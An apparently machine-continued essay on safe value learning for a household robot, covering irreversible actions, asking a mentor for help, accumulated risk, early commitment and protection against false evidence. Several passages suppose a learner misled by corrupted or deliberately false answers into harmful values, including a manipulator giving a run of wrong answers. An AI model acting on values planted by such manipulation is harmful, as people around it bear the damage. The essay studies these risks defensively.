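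This arrangement preserves most of the benefits that would otherwise be lost, because the robot can do most chores without settling every question. It depends on the robot recognizing which actions people can't undo. Burning paper is easy to recognize as irreversible, but repeating a private remark to the neighbours is harder, and a series of reversible steps can add up to something irreversible.

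In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreparable mistakes. Their agent can act or ask a mentor. Its score each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these, so one very low score makes the overall score very low. The agent never sees these scores and learns only from the mentor's answers. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

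They also prove that the agent can escape this dilemma when an ordinary online learner could learn the mentor's policy. The agent's extra risk over the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero as the planned running time grows. The result requires that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic approach as acting when the situation is close to one the agent has already asked about, and asking otherwise. It also covers limiting total irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe.

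Risk also adds up for the household robot. If it makes one irreversible choice a day, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 31%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per choice must be no more than about one in 365,000. If each risk comes from ignoring one hypothesis, then at a 10% error rate, ruling out a hypothesis under this stricter limit takes six net contradictions instead of five.

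### The case for committing early

A designer might still want the robot to settle on one hypothesis early, so that people know when it has stopped changing. Kleinberg and colleagues found a conflict between making few mistakes and making the last mistake early, but it disappears when the list of candidates is finite, so it gives no reason to settle early in that case. For a list of N, they give an algorithm that makes at most log2 N mistakes and also has the earliest guaranteed last mistake. It deletes candidates that contradict the examples, and after each of its own mistakes it doubles the weight of the surviving candidates that would have avoided that mistake. With an infinite list, a learner has to favour candidates near the top to make its last mistake early, so committing early helps only if the designer has put the right values there.

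Protection against false evidence is a better reason. If new answers can revive a hypothesis, so can mistakes or manipulation, and some hypotheses are terrible. Michael Cohen, who worked with Hutter on the pessimistic agent, makes a related argument in the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Suppose an agent correctly understands what counts as evidence about human values. It could presumably learn almost any utility function from the right observations, so some finite series of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory and could, with tiny probability, produce exactly that series. Nobody can therefore guarantee with probability 1 that the agent will always be safe.

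Cohen expects that such an agent would still be safe in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner can handle. Cohen is also willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. One commenter suggests that designers aim to bound the probability that the agent is still far from optimal at a given time. Another describes delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent drops improbable hypotheses and lets an advisor act when it isn't confident that an action is safe. This method has a performance guarantee for small, well-behaved environments, provided the advisor never falls into a trap and sometimes acts optimally. The agent requires more confidence as its plans reach further into the future.

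Cohen's long-run argument is weaker for a robot that allows values to change. An ordinary posterior accumulates evidence, so a false hypothesis needs an ever longer run of errors to recover. A minimum probability stops this accumulation. With a minimum of 0.1% and a 10% error rate, four wrong answers in a row put the false hypothesis ahead, and a robot that asks ten questions a day can expect such a run within about three years. With a minimum of one in ten million, it takes eight wrong answers in a row, and the expected wait is roughly 30,000 years. These waits assume that errors are independent, but someone who wants to mislead the robot could give all eight wrong answers in a few minutes.

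If a robot keeps a hypothesis such as "everyone is better off dead", false evidence could later make it seem likely and lead the robot to do harm. This risk can outweigh the loss from wrongly dropping the hypothesis by so much that designers should exclude it before the robot asks its first question. They can do this for a few extreme hypotheses, because they already have better evidence about those than an owner's answers will ever provide. They can't settle in advance whether a particular owner treasures the letters in the attic, because they have no such evidence about it.
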